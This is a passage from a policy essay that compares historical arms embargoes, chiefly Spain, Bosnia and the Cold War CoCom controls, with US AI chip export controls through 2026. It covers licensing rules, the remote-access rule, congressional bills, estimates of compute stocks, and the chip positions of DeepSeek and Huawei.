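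This is what one would expect if neighbours were passing weapons on, as Croatia did, but the study could not observe smuggling. Neighbours may also buy arms for their own defence. The study found that countries next to an embargoed war were not more likely to end up in a war between states, which makes the defensive explanation less likely without ruling it out. The 70 per cent figure is less exact than it looks, because it comes from a logarithmic scale on which a country's first purchase can count for more than a large increase in existing purchases.

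Other researchers are more favourable to embargoes. Hultman and Peksen (2017), in *Successful or Counterproductive Coercion*, compared sanctions with battle deaths in internal conflicts. Economic sanctions and threats of an arms embargo tended to increase the killing, but arms embargoes in force tended to reduce it. A review for the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) concluded that sanctions succeed in only about 30 per cent of cases and are most likely to work when they target military capability in a civil war. Jadoon and Early (2024) found that governments weakened by an embargo may turn to repressing civilians, though less so if they can still buy arms elsewhere.

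Tierney and these later researchers mostly ask different questions, so they disagree less than it seems. An embargo can reduce the total number of deaths and still leave the better-armed side in control. Such an embargo would count as a success in an average across many wars, but the Bosnian government would not have considered it one.

### CoCom

The precedent people most often use for AI chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a Cold War group of Western governments that kept militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and its allies between 1949 and 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement" among the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. The members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods, which included computers and software, telecommunications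 systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. They kept the arrangement quiet because European governments did not want to be seen discriminating against the Soviet bloc. China came under a related but stricter set of controls, known as ChinCom, during the Korean War.

In Spain the embargo was a set of voluntary promises, and neither side had enough weapons in stock for a long war. In Bosnia the Security Council's embargo bound every state, and one side already had the heavy weapons. CoCom was a group of supplier countries that quietly restricted trade with one bloc to protect their own lead. Its controls could not disarm the Soviet Union, which had an enormous stock of arms and factories to make more, but the Soviets were short of advanced computers and of the machines and skills to make them. CoCom was meant to have an uneven effect, and it resembles the American chip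 controls, which also single out one main target, more closely than the other two embargoes do.

Whether CoCom held back Soviet computing is still disputed. Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later calculated, partly from documents that a Soviet insider had leaked, that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and both came from officials with an interest in strict controls. The economist Philip Hanson concluded more cautiously that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

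### How the controls leaked

The Soviet Union got a great deal of Western technology anyway. The KGB, its security service, set up a department to acquire it in 1963, and by the early 1980s about 1,000 of its agents were working to steal technology abroad, about 60 of them from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in the country's hands. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* mentions a smuggling ring that supplied semiconductor equipment from 1977 to 1980 and the diversion of a powerful VAX computer in 1983.

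Members weakened the controls by asking for exceptions, which they did thousands of times a year during the détente of the 1970s. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union precision machines for grinding ball bearings, which probably helped it build more accurate missiles.

The best-known leak involved Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company. In the early 1980s they sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian paperwork listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese paperwork listed an older model that CoCom did not restrict. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests, but it had less reason to obey the rules after learning that French firms were selling similar machines, and it changed its mind. After discovering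 the sale in 1987, the United States imposed sanctions on the Norwegian supplier and banned Toshiba products.

Smuggled computers often helped the Soviet economy less than one might expect. Galeev and Sastry, citing Soviet archives, describe a truck factory, arms plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer, sometimes outbidding one another. Soviet engineers also copied Western designs, but by the time they had equipped a factory to make the copy, Western firms had newer designs. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb and spread the technology it obtained. If so, Soviet planning caused some of the lag that people attribute to CoCom.

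### Lessons drawn in 2025

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons for the controls on China. The first is that lists of banned goods grow, because most technology has both civilian and military uses and no politician wants to look soft. Mastanduno gave the example of supercomputers in an interview for the Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*. CoCom could ban them, but the Soviets might link personal computers together to get something close. This created pressure to ban personal computers too, although anyone could buy them in a shop. The second lesson is that longer lists are harder to enforce, so more goods leak. The third is that allies come to resent the controls, particularly when Washington uses them for other purposes or punishes foreign companies.

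Galeev and Sastry are more inclined to think that CoCom worked, but they agree that leaks were its main weakness. They attribute the leaks largely to poor tracking, since CoCom often didn't know where goods were after they left the factory. For AI chips, they favour a registry of where the chips are.

Both papers describe China as a harder target than the Soviet Union was. Its companies absorb foreign technology well and sell their own products around the world. It can recruit experts from leading chip companies, and it can retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. But in the submarine case, the Soviet Union needed only a few machines. Training large AI models takes tens of thousands of chips, so a few successful smugglers would make less difference.

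Mastanduno still thinks the controls are worth having if the list stays short, though he expects them to help only modestly in keeping the United States ahead. Lind adds that the time gained is valuable only if the country uses it to invest in its own research and workforce.

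## What do the AI chip controls forbid, and whom do they bind?

The American chip controls share CoCom's aim of keeping a rival behind, but one government writes them and can change them without asking its allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues the main rules. It has tightened and loosened them, and it once abandoned a rule two days before companies had to comply with it. By December 2026 the rules bound companies in China and in countries on good terms with the United States, including Singapore and Brazil.

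### How a licence works

A company can sometimes export a controlled chip if it gets a license from BIS. Its application states the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments can also review the application, and if the departments disagree, the dispute goes to more senior officials and finally to the president. BIS can refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as a bar on resale.

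The rules also set the standard officials use to review licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the exporter gives an unusually good reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. The exporter needs a licence either way, but moving a chip from the first standard to the second can reopen a market.

Knowingly exporting without a licence is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for each violation. The maximum penalties under the American ban on arms for Spain were $10,000 and five years. Under the chip rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking who the final customer is. The Polish syndicate whose rifles left for Uruguay but arrived in Bilbao would have had difficulty defending itself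 under that standard.

Most of the thresholds use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of calculations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip from 2024, does nearly 2,000 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

### From October 2022 to May 2025

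The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, required a licence to send China any chip that reached two thresholds, one for calculating speed and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. It also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and H100, reached both thresholds. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which were about as good at AI calculations but needed no licence because their links to other chips were slower.

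The next rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), ended those sales from November 2023. It dropped the test for links and limited both TPP and TPP per square millimetre of chip, to stop designers from evading the limits by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones.

It also changed which sales needed a licence. Under the first rule, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could usually buy what its parent in Shanghai could not. From late 2023, the requirement covered any firm that had its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent had its headquarters, in Macau or a country in the regulations' Country Group D:5. That group lists the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so the chip controls rest directly on a list of arms embargoes. The rule also required licences for exports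 to some 40 other countries, including the Gulf states, partly because chips might travel through them to China.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Eighteen close allies could have bought freely, arms-embargoed countries could have bought almost nothing, and most other countries would have had quotas of roughly 50,000 top chips over three years unless a government or data-centre operator obtained better terms. The rule also covered the weights (the learned numbers) of certain advanced models. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, an alert from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

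Chip companies and allied governments protested. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that companies then spent well over a year unsure which parts of the rule still applied, because BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

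### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones. Under the foreign direct product rule, American controls apply to a foreign-made chip if its makers used certain American technology or software, or if the factory depends on equipment made with such technology. Nearly all advanced chips meet that test, because American firms supply much of the world's chip design software and some of the essential machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment.

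The regulations also apply after a chip's first sale. Sending it from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") or transferring it to a new owner within the same country (an "in-country transfer") can require an American licence. Under rules like these, the DuPont bombs that reached the Condor Legion through Germany would have needed Washington's permission for the shipment from Germany to Spain.

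The controls also bind foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. If a designer is not on an approved list, the foundry must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip until someone shows otherwise. Without this presumption, a Chinese company could describe its AI chip as something harmless and have a foreign factory make it.

### Selling the H20 and the H200 to China

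Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule by designing the H20, a chip for the Chinese market with about 15 per cent of the H200's TPP. It was slow for training, but its fast memory made it useful for running models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. The government reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the chip, and Nvidia sold few more.

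President Trump then announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales to China of the much stronger H200 and of AMD's MI325X in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the fee took the form of an import tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, put the announcement into law. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads and writes its main memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that the change does not cover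 buyers or uses that the regulations restrict. The H200 falls under both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed them and still face a presumption of denial.

Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume that the seller ships to American customers, and exporters have to show that the sales will not leave American buyers short. The Non-Intervention Agreement had no comparable provision for keeping one side better supplied than the other.

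Nvidia argues that if Chinese developers cannot buy American chips, they will build on those of Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, and the United States will lose income and influence. Critics in Congress reply that Chinese developers lack compute above all, and that an H200 supplies more than six times as much as an H20. It is hard to judge between them without knowing how quickly Chinese factories could replace the imports. A mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken sale, however, because a government can allow sales later but cannot recover chips that have reached a Chinese data centre.

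### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent American chips that it was barred from buying. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that a data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully hold American chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing.

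The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closes much of this gap. It requires a licence to ship the chips to any data centre in the world if the shipper knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Officials review these applications case by case. The rule still does not treat the rental itself as an export.

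Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that a leading developer connects. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A Chinese company could presumably still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected centres. That would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but less so for running a finished model for many users. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

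The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion to China likely. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in these five countries if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

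BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the control system, and that it may ban exports to the companies involved. The London Committee could only ask an accused government to explain itself. BIS's threat is stronger because most countries want more American chips than they have.

The rest of the rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and further limits how foundries can overcome the presumption about AI chips, especially for designers in restricted countries. The table shows which buyers needed a licence in December 2026 for a chip above the control thresholds.

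| Buyer | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| In China, for a chip no stronger than the H200 | Yes, reviewed case by case, with a cap on volume |
| In China, for a Blackwell chip | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Company with Chinese headquarters, anywhere | Yes |
| Local company in the five newly listed countries | Yes |
| American company in those five countries | No, but the seller must report the sale |
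| Company in the Gulf states | Yes |
| Local company in Britain or Japan | No, unless its data centre will rent significant compute to companies from arms-embargoed countries |

It is unclear who now decides such matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Because of an executive order, the rule and the press release both say "super intelligence" where earlier documents said "artificial intelligence". "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls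 the rule the first policy response to a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang denies sharing sensitive information.

### The bills in Congress

Because the president and a few departments can change the rules quickly, some members of Congress want to write parts of them into law. Three bills have gone the furthest. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the version a House committee approved in January 2026 would let two committees review licences for 30 days, much as Congress reviews arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips. The MATCH Act would push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese companies make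 some of the machines Chinese factories most need, and American rules alone do not cover all of those machines.

In July, Senator Jim Banks got the first of these into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing objected to the plan to put all three there (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

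On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that it takes language from all three bills. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) cite Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under President Biden, as saying that the text would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. The softened MATCH Act would still forbid the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies may now sell to China. The House could vote within days, and the bill would then need the Senate's approval and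 the president's signature.

Much of this would repeat what BIS already does, but a statute would make the policy harder to drop, because a president cannot abandon a statute by announcement, as Trump did with a regulation in May 2025. Congress did something similar in January 1937, when it replaced the State Department's attempts at persuasion with a criminal law. That law lasted until the war in Spain ended, although by then many Americans thought it had hurt the wrong side.

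### Unequal by design

The Spanish embargo formally applied equally to both sides, and its defenders could not admit to wanting the Rebels to gain from it. The chip controls openly target particular countries. The United States, which writes them, is one of the two main rivals in AI and does not limit its own supply. Neither side in the Spanish war could restrict the other's purchases by regulation, so Franco's navy had to sink or capture the ships carrying arms to the Republic.

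The Spanish embargo was meant to be impartial, so its uneven effect was evidence that it had failed, and the Republic objected to it on those grounds. Washington intends the chip controls to be uneven, so their critics can't make the same objection. China has argued on other grounds, and in December 2022 it filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. A better question is whether the controls disadvantage the countries they were meant to. The five countries on the November list have no part in the contest between Washington and Beijing beyond hosting data centres, yet their own companies now need permission to buy chips that American companies in the same cities can import freely.

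Like an ordinary embargo, the controls also stop or slow new sales but do not take back chips already delivered. A Chinese company that bought H800s in early 2023 still owned them lawfully after the October rule banned further sales, and it can go on using them. If it sells them to another company in China, American law may treat the sale as a transfer that needs a licence, but American officials have no practical way to enforce this there.

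They can do more about chips in other countries. Under the November rule, a data centre that starts renting significant compute to Chinese companies needs a licence even if its chips arrived years earlier. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster warns that some of the rule's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements are open to challenge. An operator who ignores the threat keeps its existing chips but may get no new ones. How much that worries an operator, or a country, depends on how soon it will need replacements.

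## How long does a large stock of chips last once supply is cut?

A data centre that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years, but it falls behind because everyone who can still buy chips is adding compute very quickly. A country can make up part of the difference by producing its own chips, as China has begun to do.

### What each country holds

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The measure leaves out memory, networking and software, so it overstates the performance of chips that are weak in those areas.

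The best public estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves some 18 per cent for the rest of the world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the world total is 17.1 million H100-equivalents and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The other figures in the table are Epoch's estimates or are derived from them.

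| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| World stock, about the start of 2026 | 17.1 million |
| China's stock, end of 2025 | About 2 million |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 0.88 million |
| Google's own chips, shipped by Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 | 2 million |
| Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre | About 1.2 million |
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 |

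Google received about as much compute in three months of 2026 as the whole of China held at the end of 2025. The Chinese total is rough because it is derived from Epoch's estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, and the top of the range for those chips is more than five times the bottom.

Other gaps in the data are harder to measure. Customs records show where chips arrive, but a Chinese company may rent chips in Malaysia that an American company owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) therefore counts ownership separately, and finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it misses the smaller Chinese makers. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated their data on Chinese computing clusters as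 a lower bound because they could include only verified systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute without a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

None of this is likely to change the order of the two countries, but it could easily move China's share by several points.

### How long a chip stays useful

Operators rarely publish how many of their chips fail each year, so any loss rate for a whole country is a guess. The evidence is better on how long chips stay in demanding work. IFP, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, found that earlier generations were used to train the most advanced models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. But the next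 generation, Blackwell, which Nvidia had begun shipping in large numbers only that year, already accounted for nearly twice as much installed compute as Hopper.

A chip too old for training can still run trained models, including ones much newer than the chip. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes engineers running a 2026 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on four AMD MI250 accelerators from 2021. Handling 64 requests at once, they produced about 1,300 tokens (word fragments) a second, or about 20 for each user, which is faster than most people read.

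Running new AI models on older chips takes software work. Newer chips can calculate directly in an 8-bit format called FP8, which uses half the memory of the older 16-bit format. Nvidia's A800, an older chip made for China, can't calculate in FP8. *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2026) describes software for running a DeepSeek model on A800s that converted whole blocks of numbers to the 16-bit format before multiplying them. The converted copies filled the memory and crashed the program. An AI agent rewrote the code to convert small tiles one at a time and use each immediately. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes similar tuning for Nvidia's H20, with separate set-ups for processing prompts and generating answers.

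Old chips also cost more to run for the same result. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. A data centre with a fixed power supply can get that gain only by buying Rubin. Otherwise, it has to find more electricity. The gap may be wider still for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times. New chips have improved in memory and networking as well as arithmetic, and counting chips in H100-equivalents leaves out the memory and networking gains.

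The Republic's Soviet fighters had the same trouble once the Messerschmitts arrived.

### A simple calculation

The size of a stock follows a short rule:

next year's stock = (1 − loss rate) × this year's stock + new supply

The loss rate is the share of compute that fails or that owners retire in a year. The illustrative numbers below assume a loss rate of 20 per cent for everyone. State A has a stock of 100 units and no new supply. State B has only 20 units but gets 15 more every year. The fourth column shows State B buying through a broker. It pays 25 per cent more for each chip and loses 8 per cent in transit, figures taken from the Republic's Polish purchases, so it gets 11 units for the money that used to buy 15. The rival can buy freely, and its stock doubles every year.

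| Year | A | B | B, with a broker's costs | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 31 | 27.0 | 200 |
| 2 | 64 | 39.8 | 32.7 | 400 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 37.2 | 800 |
| 4 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 40.8 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 57.0 | 43.7 | 3,200 |

A's stock shrinks fastest in the first years, because it loses 20 per cent of what remains each year. B's stock overtakes A's in the fourth year, or in the fifth if B has to pay the broker. B's growth also slows, and its stock levels off at 75, where the 20 per cent it loses each year equals the 15 it gains. With the broker's costs, it levels off at about 55.

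After four years A's stock is 2.6 per cent the size of the rival's and B's is 3.3 per cent, so the difference between A and B matters little compared with how far both trail the rival. Doubling is a cautious assumption, because Epoch finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate the rival would have about 3,900 units after four years, and A's stock would be about 1 per cent of that.

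The missing failure rates are therefore less of a problem than they seem. Even if A's chips never failed, it would hold only 6 per cent of the doubling rival's stock after four years. The loss rate greatly affects how many models A can run at home, but has much less effect on its rank.

The example assumes that B's money buys a constant 15 units of compute a year. This is unfair to B because chips improve, and a broker who can find newer ones delivers more compute for the same price. However, brokers may have only last year's models to sell.

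The rule can also be applied, very roughly, to China. Suppose China began 2026 with 2 million H100-equivalents, lost 20 per cent of them, and gained only Huawei's 0.88 million. It would end the year with about 2.5 million. If the world's stock of 17.1 million shrank at the same rate and Nvidia added 23 million, China's share would fall from 12 per cent to about 7, or to about 4 without Huawei. Epoch's estimate from October 2026 is higher, at about 10 per cent. These estimates are too rough to rely on heavily, but a higher share is what one would expect if foreign chips were still arriving. The controls have slowed the flow of chips to China but have not stopped it.

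### DeepSeek's stockpile

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a chip stock that stayed useful after an export rule cut off supply. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes its founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying the fund went from a single chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. According to *The Madness of High-Flyer*, a 2023 Chinese interview by 暗涌Waves, the fund's second large computer cost a billion yuan and held about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. High-Flyer had bought them before the October 2022 rule. At the time, only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, owned that many chips.

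China bought a second batch of chips legally because the first rule did not cover Nvidia's A800 and H800. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, told the House science committee that Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the year when it could sell those chips there. Nobody outside Nvidia knows how much of that came from AI chips. Former officials told Allen that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, ten months before it changed the rule. Epoch AI estimates that the models Nvidia made specially for China accounted for about 15 per cent of its AI chip sales whenever it was allowed to sell them.

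DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and released it in December 2024, more than a year after sales of the chip had ended. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rated it competitive with the leading closed models of the time, though weaker at recalling facts. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to 2,000 chips running for 58 days. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with 30.84 million hours for Meta's Llama 3.1, which used the better H100 and performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and it excludes the experiments before the final run. Even so, a developer with a modest stock and good engineers could clearly come close to the leaders two years into the controls.

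Efficiency gains like these let a stock of chips do more work, but they are hard to keep from competitors. DeepSeek published its methods, so companies with far more chips could use them too.

DeepSeek has complained of a chip shortage throughout. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published that December, reported that the company's model matched GPT-5 on reasoning tests but had less knowledge of the world than the best closed models, because it had been trained with less compute. The next model, V4, came out in April 2026 and, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), equalled American models of that spring on many measures. But Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that the company could not serve V4 at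 full volume, and said it would have to wait until Huawei's new systems shipped in quantity later in the year.

The most detailed account is in leaked minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors. According to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders and had about a twentieth of their computing power. He attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to compute. He said the largest American models had around 800 billion active parameters (the numbers a model uses for each token), compared with tens of billions for Chinese models, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the American ones even if it spent all its new funding on chips.

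DeepSeek had not confirmed the minutes when they appeared in July 2026, and Fortune (2026) noted that Bloomberg had not verified them. But Fortune also reported that Liang suspended a funding round partly out of frustration at the coverage, which suggests the minutes were not entirely invented. Liang was asking for money, so he had a reason to blame a lack of resources.

The minutes also give DeepSeek's holdings as about 20,000 Nvidia H-series equivalents, most of them delivered in the previous two months. If that is right, the company had fewer than 10,000 before. An A100 has about a third of an H100's compute, so the hedge fund's well-known stock of 10,000 A100s equals only about 3,200 H100s, less any that have failed. DeepSeek built V3 and its reputation on its stockpile, but by the middle of 2026 it depended on new deliveries.

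Some of that flow was Chinese chips. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the same minutes, reports that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. Liang reportedly said those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

### What China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. With fewer and slower chips, Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

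In 2026 the main limit is memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Only a few companies make it well, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. In the months before the restriction took effect, Chinese firms bought roughly 13 million stacks, most of which Epoch assumes went to Huawei. Huawei still depends on these stacks for its 2026 output, according to Epoch's breakdown.

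| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | The stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Epoch expects Huawei's HBM stockpile to run out this year. Memory bought over a few months will then have covered about two years of production, and Huawei will have to replace it with Chinese or smuggled HBM. On Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch calls its smuggling estimate speculative, and Chinese memory output is nearly as uncertain. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* guessed that China could make enough in 2026 for about 600,000 H100-class chips, well above Epoch's estimate.

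China's chipmaking tools limit how good its chips can be. China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, so Huawei's manufacturer SMIC has to use older ones and print fine patterns in several passes. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. Huawei can make larger chips or put more of them in a package, but larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three or four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch estimates that Huawei's output in 2030 will be 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028.

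Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its current system links 384 of them, against 72 in an Nvidia rack, and one due at the end of 2026 will link 8,192. Liang reportedly told investors that the 8,192-chip systems were comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell systems in performance and price, and that Huawei's real problem was making enough of them. Epoch is more doubtful. Huawei doesn't publish the figures needed to tell how well thousands of chips communicate, and processors sit idle while they wait for data to cross a crowded network.

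Chinese chips are more useful for running models than for training them. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a run and went back to Nvidia. By June 2026 Huawei's chips had done some of the later refining of a DeepSeek model, but Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with full training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 per cent of them on Western hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu AI, that documented training on Huawei chips, though the developers of at least 40 per cent of top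 models gave no indication of what hardware they used. However, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as beginning to power training runs.

The Republic's factories were in a similar position. They turned out plenty of shells and no tanks.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia's main argument for selling to China is that developers there will otherwise build on Huawei's chips, which implies that those chips can at least partly replace Nvidia's. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the day DeepSeek came out on Huawei first would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia’s AI Empire?* quotes him as saying that Huawei "has got China covered" if the controls keep American firms out.

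The mechanism Huang describes is real, though he has a financial interest in selling chips. Much of Nvidia's advantage lies in its software, CUDA, which improved over many years as demanding customers found its faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to work on it, and each model they move to CANN exposes faults that Huawei can fix.

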